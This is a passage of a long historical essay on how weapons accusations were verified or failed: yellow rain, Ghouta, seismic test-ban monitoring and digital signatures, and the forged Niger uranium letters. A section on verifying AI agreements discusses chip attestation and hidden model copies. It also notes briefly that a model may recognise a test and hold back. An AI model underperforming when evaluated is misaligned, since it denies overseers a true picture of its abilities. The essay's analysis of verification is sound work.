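Bee droppings don't explain the trichothecenes. Nearly all the positive results came from Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which worked under a government contract. Mirocha, Pawlosky and colleagues (1983) reported concentrations of up to 143 parts per million and argued that these toxins do not occur naturally on the materials they tested. A second laboratory, at Rutgers University, examined a sample that ABC News had obtained. Rosen and Rosen (1982), in *Presence of four Fusarium mycotoxins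 and synthetic material in 'yellow rain'*, reported several toxins and signs of polyethylene glycol, a man-made compound.

Government laboratories could not reproduce these findings. The table gives the counts that Meselson and Robinson collected.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Positive for trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | about 80 of blood and urine | nearly 40% |
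| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | none |
| Porton Down, Britain | about 50 environmental, 20 biomedical | none |
| Swedish defence research institute | about 50 | none |

French government scientists found none either. The most telling case is the sample with 143 parts per million, a yellow material that a plane had supposedly sprayed near Phu Bia in March 1981. The Army laboratory and Porton Down each tested a separate portion with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and found none.

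Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. Tucker cites a Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes vanish from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. Yet the Phu Bia sample was seven months old when it went to Minnesota, and Haig had told Congress that the toxins could still be detected months after an attack. Rapid decay would also make the Minnesota results on vegetation harder to believe. The blood tests have a similar problem. In Army experiments on monkeys, HT-2, a breakdown product of T-2, disappeared so fast that testing for it was useful only in the first six hours after exposure. Refugees gave blood weeks after the attacks they reported because the trek from Laos to the Thai camps was so long.

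Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination. In the four years before it took on the yellow rain work, Mirocha's laboratory in Minnesota had published more than twenty papers on research with much larger amounts of trichothecenes, including T-2. A trace left on glassware could have produced a false positive. Testing *controls*, samples from people or places that nobody claims were attacked, would have shown any such contamination. Haig and Shultz both said that the controls were clean, but the laboratory published only a small fraction of its more than 250 control results.

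An April 1987 report by Richard Torian, who worked at the Army's medical intelligence centre, lists blood and urine results for 146 people it identifies as controls, 24 of whom tested positive. Torian concluded that the samples from alleged victims could not serve as evidence of an attack. *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007) counts 26 positives among 146 alleged victims. If both counts are right and the laboratory applied the same standard to each group, the test was positive for 18 percent of the alleged victims and 16 percent of the controls. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which makes a positive result weaker evidence than the legislator's transcript.

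Torian's figures also need some caution. Meselson received a copy in the post from an anonymous sender, and Katz and Singer, who worked from 8,529 declassified pages, say that every control was negative. Canadian scientists had found trichothecenes in 5 of 270 Thai people who had never reported an attack, which suggested that some of the toxin came from mouldy food. Watson objected that the Thai people tested ate refrigerated food, in which moulds can make T-2, while Hmong villagers had no refrigerators.

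### The case for the charge

The United States has never withdrawn its accusation over Southeast Asia, and some of the analysts who helped make it still defended it when Tucker wrote. Katz and Singer made the most thorough later defence. They sorted the evidence into twelve blocks, scored each for reliability and for how well it fitted three explanations (attacks, natural causes and fabrication), and found that attacks fitted best. They couldn't say who the attackers were, which agent they had used or why they had attacked.

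Critics of the bee-feces explanation point out that it doesn't account for the illnesses and deaths, the reports of attacks by artillery and landmine, or the 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan. More than 60 percent of the refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. Others have asked why bees would defecate only on villages that were resisting a communist government.

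Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Bees defecated all over the region, but people were likely to mistake the droppings for poison only where aircraft were attacking them and foreigners were asking about gas. A match between a reported gas attack and a known battle means little, because fighting was frequent and witnesses could not date an event to within four months. Robert Gates admitted at his 1991 confirmation hearings for CIA director that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false.

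Katz and Singer also counted related evidence several times in their scores, because they treated the interviews, the attack data and the coincidences between countries as separate blocks even though all three draw on refugee testimony. They rated the toxin analyses highly reliable while conceding that, with poor custody and too few controls, the toxins could not be attributed to an attack with certainty. They tested their method on a real anthrax outbreak with a known cause, which was a fair test, but they also used fictional cases from Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law & Order*.

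A few findings still lack a confirmed explanation. Laboratories at Minnesota and Rutgers both reported toxins in the organs of a dead Khmer Rouge soldier. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that the detection of polyethylene glycol in the ABC News sample was probably a false positive, and the pollen in that sample was hollow, like the pollen in bee droppings. Meselson and Robinson accept that troops used riot-control agents, and Tucker thinks an unknown incapacitating chemical is possible. The samples from the investigation no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the tests.

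### A false charge without a forger

No one has shown that anybody faked a sample or a test result. Some refugees may have made up stories, and a former CIA official accused the agency of distorting its analysis for political reasons, but the charge would have failed even if neither had happened. The yellow spots came from bees. The integrity of the samples was impossible to establish, because refugees had gathered most of them and passed them to relief workers or officials without a *chain of custody*, an unbroken record of who has held a sample since it was collected. Anyone along the way could have swapped or contaminated one. The choice of witnesses and the publication of controls were both selective. Even a real trace of toxin in someone's blood did not show that it came from a weapon.

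Officials made this worse by committing early to a specific toxin and culprit. After Haig's speech, they had to defend both, and evidence against either became an embarrassment. Haig's report relied on a Lao pilot who had defected and "surmised" that the rockets he fired contained poison. More than a year before the report, the embassy in Bangkok had told Washington that an American Air Force pilot had questioned the defector again and thought it very unlikely that the rockets contained poison. In 1985 the joint team reported that the information on yellow rain in Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government never published that finding, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it from declassified telegrams.

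The Soviet Union blamed the toxins on American herbicides and napalm, which it said had let mould-bearing elephant grass spread through Vietnam and send spores into neighbouring countries. Scientists found this far-fetched, and it increased suspicion of the Soviet Union. But an accused party that doesn't know where the evidence came from may offer a bad explanation, so a bad explanation is weak evidence of guilt.

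Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defends the decision to speak out, arguing that intelligence is not a court case and that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. That is a good argument for raising an alarm and demanding access, but Haig went further and announced a conclusion. Tucker suggests requiring less proof to express concern or request an inspection than to punish a country. Under that standard, the United States could have pressed its case in 1981 without naming a toxin.

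Governments were slow to learn from the affair. In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, mainly citing in public a chemical linked to nerve gas that was reportedly found in one secretly collected soil sample. No neutral laboratory had confirmed the finding. Five years later, a US-led coalition invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. *T-2 mycotoxin*, a toxicology review from 2017, still presents the yellow rain charge as established fact, even though the evidence for it has been discredited.

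### Samples that an accused country can check

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out how to investigate such a charge. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may enter any area the alleged attack could have affected, visit hospitals and refugee camps, and interview and examine people. They take the samples themselves, seal and label each container, and record every handover. The accused country may keep a portion of each sample, so it can run its own tests if it doubts the result.

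Samples that need analysis elsewhere usually go first to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there check the seals and divide each sample into portions, known as *split samples*, for different laboratories. They add *blind controls*, which look like the real samples but contain either none of the suspected chemical or an amount that only the OPCW knows, and they do not tell the laboratories which samples are which. If old residue on the glassware caused the Minnesota positives, some of the controls without the chemical would probably have tested positive too. Outside evaluators of AI systems could similarly mix transcripts from a harmless model in with the suspicious ones.

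The Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse the samples. To be designated, a laboratory must be accredited and do well in a series of proficiency tests. In each test, the OPCW sends samples containing undisclosed chemicals, and the laboratory has 15 days to identify them. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that is not in the samples.

If two laboratories each wrongly report a nerve agent in 5 percent of clean samples, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same clean sample only once in 400 times. But this covers only laboratory mistakes. If someone planted the chemical before the inspectors arrived, both laboratories will correctly find it, and the chain of custody will be intact from then on.

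### Ghouta, 2013

Investigators faced that worry in Syria. On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Convention, so the United Nations led the investigation, with staff from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. The team, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, was already in Damascus investigating earlier allegations and reached the first site five days after the attack.

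The team interviewed more than 50 survivors, medical workers and rescuers, collected 30 environmental samples, and took blood, urine or hair from 34 patients. Two OPCW-designated laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the medical ones. In its report of 16 September, the team found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin. The UN secretary-general said 85 percent of the blood samples tested positive for sarin.

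The team acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. Many people had walked over the sites before it arrived, and some turned up carrying suspected munitions, so it warned that someone might have moved or manipulated evidence. The laboratories also disagreed about traces in some of the environmental samples. The blood results were much harder to fake than a contaminated rocket fragment, which someone could carry to a site. Sarin leaves a detectable trace by binding to proteins in a living person's blood, so a forger would have had to expose dozens of people to the nerve agent.

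Syria's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels. Its ally Russia had at first suggested that videos of the victims had appeared online before the attack. The upload dates looked too early because YouTube used California time. After the UN report, a Russian deputy foreign minister called it one-sided, and President Bashar al-Assad told Fox News that anyone could make sarin at home. By then the argument was mostly about who had fired the rockets, which the UN team had no mandate to determine.

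## Nuclear test monitoring: trusting an instrument on the other side's land

The United Nations team reached Ghouta five days after the attack, when other people had already walked over the sites. An instrument installed beforehand avoids that problem, but it usually has to stand on the land of the country it monitors. American engineers faced this difficulty in the early 1970s when designing seismic stations for a proposed treaty banning all nuclear tests. The stations would sit in boreholes in the Soviet Union and send seismic data to the United States. The Americans needed to know that nobody had replaced the signal from a bomb with one from a quiet day, and the Soviets needed proof that the station was sending only seismic data.

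Ordinary encryption would have satisfied only the Americans, because the host country couldn't have read the messages to check whether they contained a spy's report.

### A message the host can read

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on the problem for nearly two decades and describes the successive designs in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*. In the first, from 1972, the station sent its data unencrypted and added a short code, now known as a message authentication code. To compute the code, the station divides the data into blocks and encrypts the first with a secret key. It mixes the result with the second block, encrypts again, and repeats this through the last block. The final result is the code, which depends on the key and on every bit of the data. Anyone who changes the data without knowing the key has to guess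 the new code. With the 64-bit codes that the US Federal Reserve used for electronic transfers, a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts.

The Soviets could read the data as the station sent it, but the authentication code looked like random digits and could have hidden a short message. The Americans would therefore hand over the key afterwards so the Soviets could recompute the code. If it matched, the Soviets could be confident that it held no hidden message. To hide one, the Americans would have had to find a key that turned that day's data into digits they had chosen, which is as hard as the calculation a Soviet forger would face. If the Americans used a new key for each short block of data, the Soviets could check each block after waiting little longer than a signal's round trip by satellite.

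### An accusation that nobody could forge

The station and the Americans held the same key, so the Americans could compute a valid code for a record of an explosion that never happened. This didn't matter if they only wanted to convince themselves. The United States needed nobody's agreement to resume atmospheric tests in 1962, after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium. But if it took a record to the United Nations, the Soviets could call it an American forgery, and the Americans could not use the code to refute them. In Bayesian terms, a dishonest accuser could produce the record as easily as an honest one, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

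Public-key cryptography, which became widely known a few years after the 1972 design, provided part of the solution. It makes possible a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can attach to data but that anyone can check with a separate public key. A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how this works. Suppose the reading is 5, the secret key is 7, and the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. The signer raises 5 to the seventh power to get 78,125, divides by 33, and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. To check it, anyone can cube 14 to get 2,744, divide by 33, and confirm that the remainder, 5, matches the reading. If someone has changed the reading to 6, the check fails.

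A forger could factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret key, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are impractical to factor. A forger could also start with an arbitrary signature, such as 2, and cube it to get a "signed" reading of 8. To prevent this, Simmons's messages also contained the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. A forger who works backwards from a random signature will almost never produce a message with all of these in the right form. The message number also reveals when someone resends an old recording.

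In the improved design, the sensor package in the borehole held the secret key and would erase it if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviets received the checking key and could inspect each message before it left the country. But the Americans had built the package and knew its secret key, so they could still forge messages.

Simmons's solution was for each party to add its own signing device. The American device signs the reading, the Soviet device signs the result, and a third party's device, such as one belonging to the United Nations, signs the Soviet device's output. Everyone can check all three signatures, but each party knows only its own secret key.

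| Who holds the secrets | Can the host forge? | Can the inspector forge? | Can outsiders rely on the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and inspector share one key | Not until it receives the key | Yes | No |
| Sensor signs with a key the inspector knows | No | Yes | No |
| Host, inspector and third party each sign | No | No | Yes, unless all three collude |

Under the third arrangement, the Soviets also can't disown a true record by publishing their own key and saying that anyone could have used it, because a forger would still need the other two keys. If the Soviets and the third party conspired, the Americans would still know which messages were genuine, but they could no longer convince anyone else. Simmons called this a complete technical solution in the 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*.

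The host's fear of hidden messages was reasonable. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviets count its Minuteman missiles without learning which silos held them. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts how work on that scheme led to the discovery that digital signatures themselves can carry secret messages. Engineers still use much of the borehole design. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes sensors that sign their data at the source, number each message and sit in an enclosure that destroys the key if someone tampers with it.

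A host can cheat by interfering with what the sensor measures, although Simmons assumed that any cheating would involve manipulating the data. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity may make its low-frequency seismic signal 70 times weaker, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. The station would then send a genuine and unaltered but misleading record. The study concluded that nobody could secretly build a cavity large enough for bombs above 10 kilotons, but a few tests of a kiloton or two might escape identification.

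### One reading, two yields

The longest dispute of the 1980s concerned much larger explosions that nobody had hidden. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1974 and observed from 1976, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. People disagreed about how large a bomb the seismic records implied, but hardly anyone doubted that the records were genuine.

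Seismologists first measure an explosion's magnitude, a logarithmic scale of the strength of its seismic waves, and then convert it to a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. The US government's own constants were secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites. With *m* for magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons, they are:

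Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

For a magnitude of 6.0, the Nevada formula gives log *Y* = (6.0 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.57, or about 370 kilotons, more than twice the limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log *Y* = (6.0 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons, within the limit. Any magnitude between about 5.7 and 6.1 implies a violation under the Nevada formula but compliance under the Semipalatinsk formula.

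The formulas differ because of the rock. Nevada lies over hot, possibly partly molten rock that absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well, so the same bomb looks larger in Kazakhstan. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

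The Semipalatinsk formula dates from 1992, so officials in the 1980s had to use the Nevada formula after subtracting a correction from each Soviet magnitude. The government set the correction at 0.2 in 1977. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argues that the evidence at the time already pointed to at least 0.4. For a magnitude of 6.0, a correction of 0.2 gives 209 kilotons and a correction of 0.4 gives 119, so the choice of correction alone could make a legal test look like a violation.

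The government's scientific advisers had deliberately recommended the low figure, to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. That was a defensible way to avoid missing violations, but it made false accusations more likely. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) blame the low figure for the accusations of the following decade.

Random error also caused confusion. Officials described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and would be just as likely to be measured at 600 or more. A 200-kiloton test would appear legal about one time in five,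 and three in a row would all appear legal less than 1 percent of the time. A country that tested at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would appear to break it in half its tests.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, they found about as many above that level. Someone who wanted to accuse either country could have cited only its ten highest estimates.

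The evidence did not clear the Soviet Union completely. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that five of the largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They thought the true correction might be larger still, or the rock unusual, but they allowed that these tests may have slightly exceeded the limit. The treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. These figures did not support the more alarming suggestion that the Soviets were testing at 300 kilotons or more.

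### Measuring the test site

The best remedy was to calibrate by recording explosions of known size at Semipalatinsk. The treaty required each side to hand over data on past tests once both had ratified it. But the US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The data that would have reduced their doubts therefore did not arrive until 1988.

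The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, moved faster. In May 1986 it reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and American seismologists soon set up three temporary stations around Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing, so at first the stations had no nuclear explosions there to record. They could still measure how well the local rock carried waves from distant earthquakes, which the correction depended on.

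The two countries then set off chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues list three joint shots in September 1987. Two 9-ton shots registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, but a 20-ton shot, which blew out of the ground, registered only 2.7. So even at a well-studied site, a larger explosion can give a weaker signal if the ground doesn't contain it.

These shots were thousands of times smaller than the bombs in dispute. In 1988 the governments went further with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into a second hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. The speed of the crushing gave an estimate of the yield that did not depend on how the rock carried seismic waves to distant stations. Comparing this estimate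 with the test's seismic magnitude directly checks the formula. For example, a Semipalatinsk test with a CORRTEX estimate of 115 kilotons and a magnitude of 6.0 would fit the Semipalatinsk formula and rule out the Nevada one.

CORRTEX had errors of its own. A one-metre mistake in the distance between the bomb and the cable could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. At the Nevada test in the experiment, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, so the United States had broken the treaty by its own preferred method. An American ambassador said the yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS agreed, reporting that Soviet seismic stations had measured the planned 140 kilotons. CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30 percent, so its result was consistent with that yield.

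By February 1990 the US government no longer spoke of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence "suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. In September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. Seismologists have kept refining the formula for Semipalatinsk, and *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) proposes another version.

Van der Vink and Paine think that officials who opposed a complete test ban deliberately prolonged the dispute. Neither was neutral, since Paine worked for the group that had set up the 1986 stations and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But the record partly supports them. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan for twelve more stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there. The following year Frank Gaffney, who had just left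 a senior Pentagon post, wrote that some officials welcomed CORRTEX because arguing about it would delay a complete ban, which CORRTEX could not help enforce.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Calibration works best when both sides share their data, but sometimes they can't. If a treaty limits the number of warheads, an inspector must be sure that the object a country dismantles is a real warhead, but the country will not reveal the warhead's design. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers had devised such proofs for computations, and in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed one for a physical object.

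The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors on the other side. The raw counts would reveal something about its shape and materials. So before the test, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count that will bring the total to an agreed number, such as 1,000. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
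| Secret starting count | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| Neutrons through a real warhead | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons through a dummy | 200 | 650 | 700 |
| Total for a dummy | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

With a real warhead, the inspector sees about 1,000 counts at every detector and learns nothing about the design. A dummy produces an excess of 150 at detector B, which is very unlikely to be an accident because chance alone makes such counts vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The host must also let the starting counts vary at random. Otherwise the totals would vary more where more neutrons had passed through, and over many tests the inspector could work out the hidden numbers.

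A dishonest host could try to start detector B at 350, so that the dummy also reaches 1,000. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the object being inspected and which goes behind a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. If the host adjusts one set to suit the dummy, there is an even chance that the inspector will put that set behind the reference warhead, where detector B would read 850 instead of 1,000. If the host adjusts both sets, the inspector will detect the fraud every time. A host that adjusts one set in each of ten rounds has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection.

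The method shows only that two objects match. If the reference is also a dummy, every test will come out clean, so the inspector needs a good reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it at random from the missiles on active duty.

### What AI agreements could borrow

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI development have similar problems. One country may want proof that another's model lacks a certain ability, while the other wants to protect its model from theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check compliance with such agreements, assuming that well-funded governments will try to cheat.

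Several of Scher and Thiergart's proposals closely resemble nuclear practice. Under nuclear treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors then check the declarations (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). Under Scher and Thiergart's proposals, countries would declare their AI chips and let inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Each chip could also carry a secret key and answer signals from servers around the world, with its response times indicating its rough location. As with the borehole sensor, anyone who extracted the key could fake the answers. Another proposal would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

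The evaluator must know that it is testing the model people actually use, and must keep its questions secret. The developer must keep secret the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. The chip could then give an *attestation*, a statement by a trusted device that it has checked something others can't see. In this case, it would state that the weights tested were the same as those in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government.

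Access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who stays for the whole evaluation can see how many times the developer ran the test, which the developer's signature on its best result would not show. Simmons's argument about forgery also applies here, because outsiders still depend on the developer's honesty if only its computers sign the record. If the developer, the evaluator and a regulator each sign with their own keys, none of them can later invent a different result alone, and the developer can't dismiss a true one as forged.

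Developers may resist sharing a full record because it could expose trade secrets. Nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes a device called the Red Box, which lets a host review monitoring data and remove sensitive parts while the inspector can still trust the rest. In an AI evaluation, though, the developer would also have to justify what it removed, because the removed parts might include the one dangerous answer.

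### Software can be copied and changed

Nuclear monitoring also benefits from a physical signal that AI monitoring lacks. In 1985 a seismic station in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of only a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Copying a model to another computer produces no such signal. An inspector can evaluate one copy perfectly while another, with its safeguards removed, runs somewhere else, so inspectors would need to know about every copy to monitor how the model is used. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to prevent the weights from leaving a data centre and watch that data centre closely. This can't help if the developer has already published the weights.

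Developers can also change a model after the inspector has left. A digital signature can prove that two files of model weights are identical, but not that two slightly different files behave alike. A short round of further training may restore an ability that an earlier version had refused to use. The inspector's result applies only to the version tested, so someone has to check that it is still the version in use.

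Limits on training are hard to enforce for a similar reason. A developer can divide the work among several data centres, each too small to attract attention, so inspectors may have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement at short notice with enough political will. But they expected most of the technical mechanisms to need years of development and judged the science of evaluation too immature to establish many important properties of a model.

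The 150-kiloton limit referred to a physical quantity that the two sides could measure in different ways until their results agreed. There is no comparable unit for a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Evaluators can calibrate a test on models whose abilities they already know. But while monitoring a bomb does not change its yield, a model may recognize a test and hold back.

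## Forged uranium letters and the cost of a false alarm

Governments in the 1980s argued about what genuine seismic records meant. Twenty years later, part of the case for invading Iraq rested on forged letters. On 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". American officials had letters that seemed to record such a purchase from Niger. Less than six weeks after the speech, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, announced that the letters were forgeries, thirteen days before the invasion began.

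### How the letters reached Washington

In late 2001 and early 2002, long before the letters arrived, Italian intelligence sent the CIA three reports of the deal. One included the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons of uranium. Talking Points Memo's *The Italian Connection, Part I* explains that the reports transcribed and summarized the forged letters, which the analysts reading them had not seen.

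The letters came from Rocco Martino, an occasional informant for several intelligence services. *Rocco Martino* (Cole, 2004) quotes a Financial Times account in which French officials asked Martino for more information on Niger's uranium, and a "market" in documents grew up. In October 2002 Martino showed the letters to Elisabetta Burba, an Italian journalist, in a Rome café. According to The American Prospect, he had sold her genuine documents about Bosnia years earlier, so she had some reason to take him seriously. Two days later she gave copies to the American embassy and asked whether they were authentic.

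Nobody has publicly established who forged the letters. Martino blamed Italian intelligence. An IAEA official quoted in Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* thought somebody had cut and pasted old letterheads and signatures.

### Names, dates and offices

The IAEA received the letters on 4 February 2003 and told American diplomats on 3 March that they were forged. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced the finding to the Security Council on 7 March. He explained in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that inspectors had compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They also questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied any deal. Iraq suggested that an official's visit to Niger in February 1999 had started the story.

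Some of the errors could be found without any comparison. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a panel that Bush had appointed, lists misspelled words, wrong titles for people and government bodies, and a reference to an out-of-date law. One letter mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Another, from October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

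### Why the agencies had not looked

An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau became suspicious within days of the letters' arrival in October 2002. The letters came with another paper about a joint military campaign by several countries, including Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other for eight years. That paper bore the same odd embassy stamp as the uranium agreement. The bureau handed out copies at a meeting with other agencies, and someone from the CIA apparently took a set and filed it in a vault.

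The CIA's nuclear analysts didn't ask for the letters until January because they believed they already had the verbatim text. They also considered the uranium story a minor part of their case. But a transcription leaves out the letterhead, stamps and signatures, which contained much of the evidence of forgery. Even after the analysts got the letters, they missed problems that the Senate Intelligence Committee, in *Niger Conclusions* (2004), called obvious.

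The CIA had doubts about the story itself. In October 2002 it persuaded the White House to drop the uranium claim from a speech, partly because the evidence was weak. But when two officials discussed the State of the Union address the following January, they talked about whether the claim would expose a secret source, and decided to cite the British because Britain had already published it. Both later said they never discussed whether the claim was credible. The CIA's director, George Tenet, did not read the speech beforehand.

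### One origin, several reports

The letters seemed to have support from elsewhere. In November 2002, a French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The following March, American officials learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same letters. A former CIA official quoted by the blog emptywheel said the agency's Rome station chief had once recognized Martino's papers as fakes and thrown him out. The CIA still circulated Italy's report because it didn't know the Italians relied on the same man.

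Retellings of a single report add no evidence, but an analyst who doesn't know where each one came from can't tell them from independent confirmation.

Other evidence was independent but weak. In February 2002, the CIA had sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract, but that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which the former prime minister took to mean uranium. According to *Niger Conclusions*, most analysts thought this made the deal more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell. The day after ElBaradei's announcement, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) defended the uranium claim by citing Wilson's trip, a report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin, and a fax found on a Somali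 businessman. But an American officer had visited the warehouse and seen what looked like bales of cotton, and the fax did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger.

Britain has stood by its own claim. Talking Points Memo quotes the Butler Report, the official British inquiry, which found that Britain did not have the forged letters when it made its assessment and that the forgery therefore did not undermine that assessment. Cole suspects that Martino was also behind Britain's supposedly independent source, but offers no proof. ElBaradei reported no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990.

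The CIA accepted the IAEA's finding within days, in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), but did not recall the three Italian reports until April, after the war had begun.

### Curveball

The same mistake had greater consequences for the claim about biological weapons. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American agencies, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had such weapons. It cited multiple sources for its claim that Iraq made them in mobile laboratories. An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on these laboratories, and three other people had supplied one each. One of the three later retracted his story. American officials had judged another a fabricator in May 2002, but the DIA did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

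German intelligence handled Curveball and refused to let the Americans question him. The DIA passed on his reports without vetting him, expecting analysts to judge whether they were credible. The analysts relied mainly on the reports' detail and technical accuracy, which a well-informed liar can supply. When satellite images showed a wall across the path the mobile laboratories supposedly took, analysts speculated that Iraq had built it to mislead anyone watching by satellite.

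In the autumn of 2002, a German official privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief didn't think this was very important because he assumed the agencies had other sources. That December, another CIA officer argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. Secretary of State Colin Powell had not heard about these doubts when he presented the laboratories Curveball had described to the Security Council in February 2003. Senior CIA officials later disagreed about who had been told.

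After the invasion, American forces found two trailers, and Curveball recognized parts in photographs of them. The apparent confirmation of his story thus came from Curveball himself. Investigators concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

The WMD Commission found that even the president's daily briefings gave a false impression of confirmation, because they repeatedly covered the same subject using material from the same source. It blamed poor intelligence work and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Its mandate did not cover how politicians used the intelligence.

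It also criticized the reasoning about Iraq's aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996, but when Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Once they counted denials and contrary facts as signs of concealment, almost nothing Iraq did could have changed their minds.

### Syria in 2013

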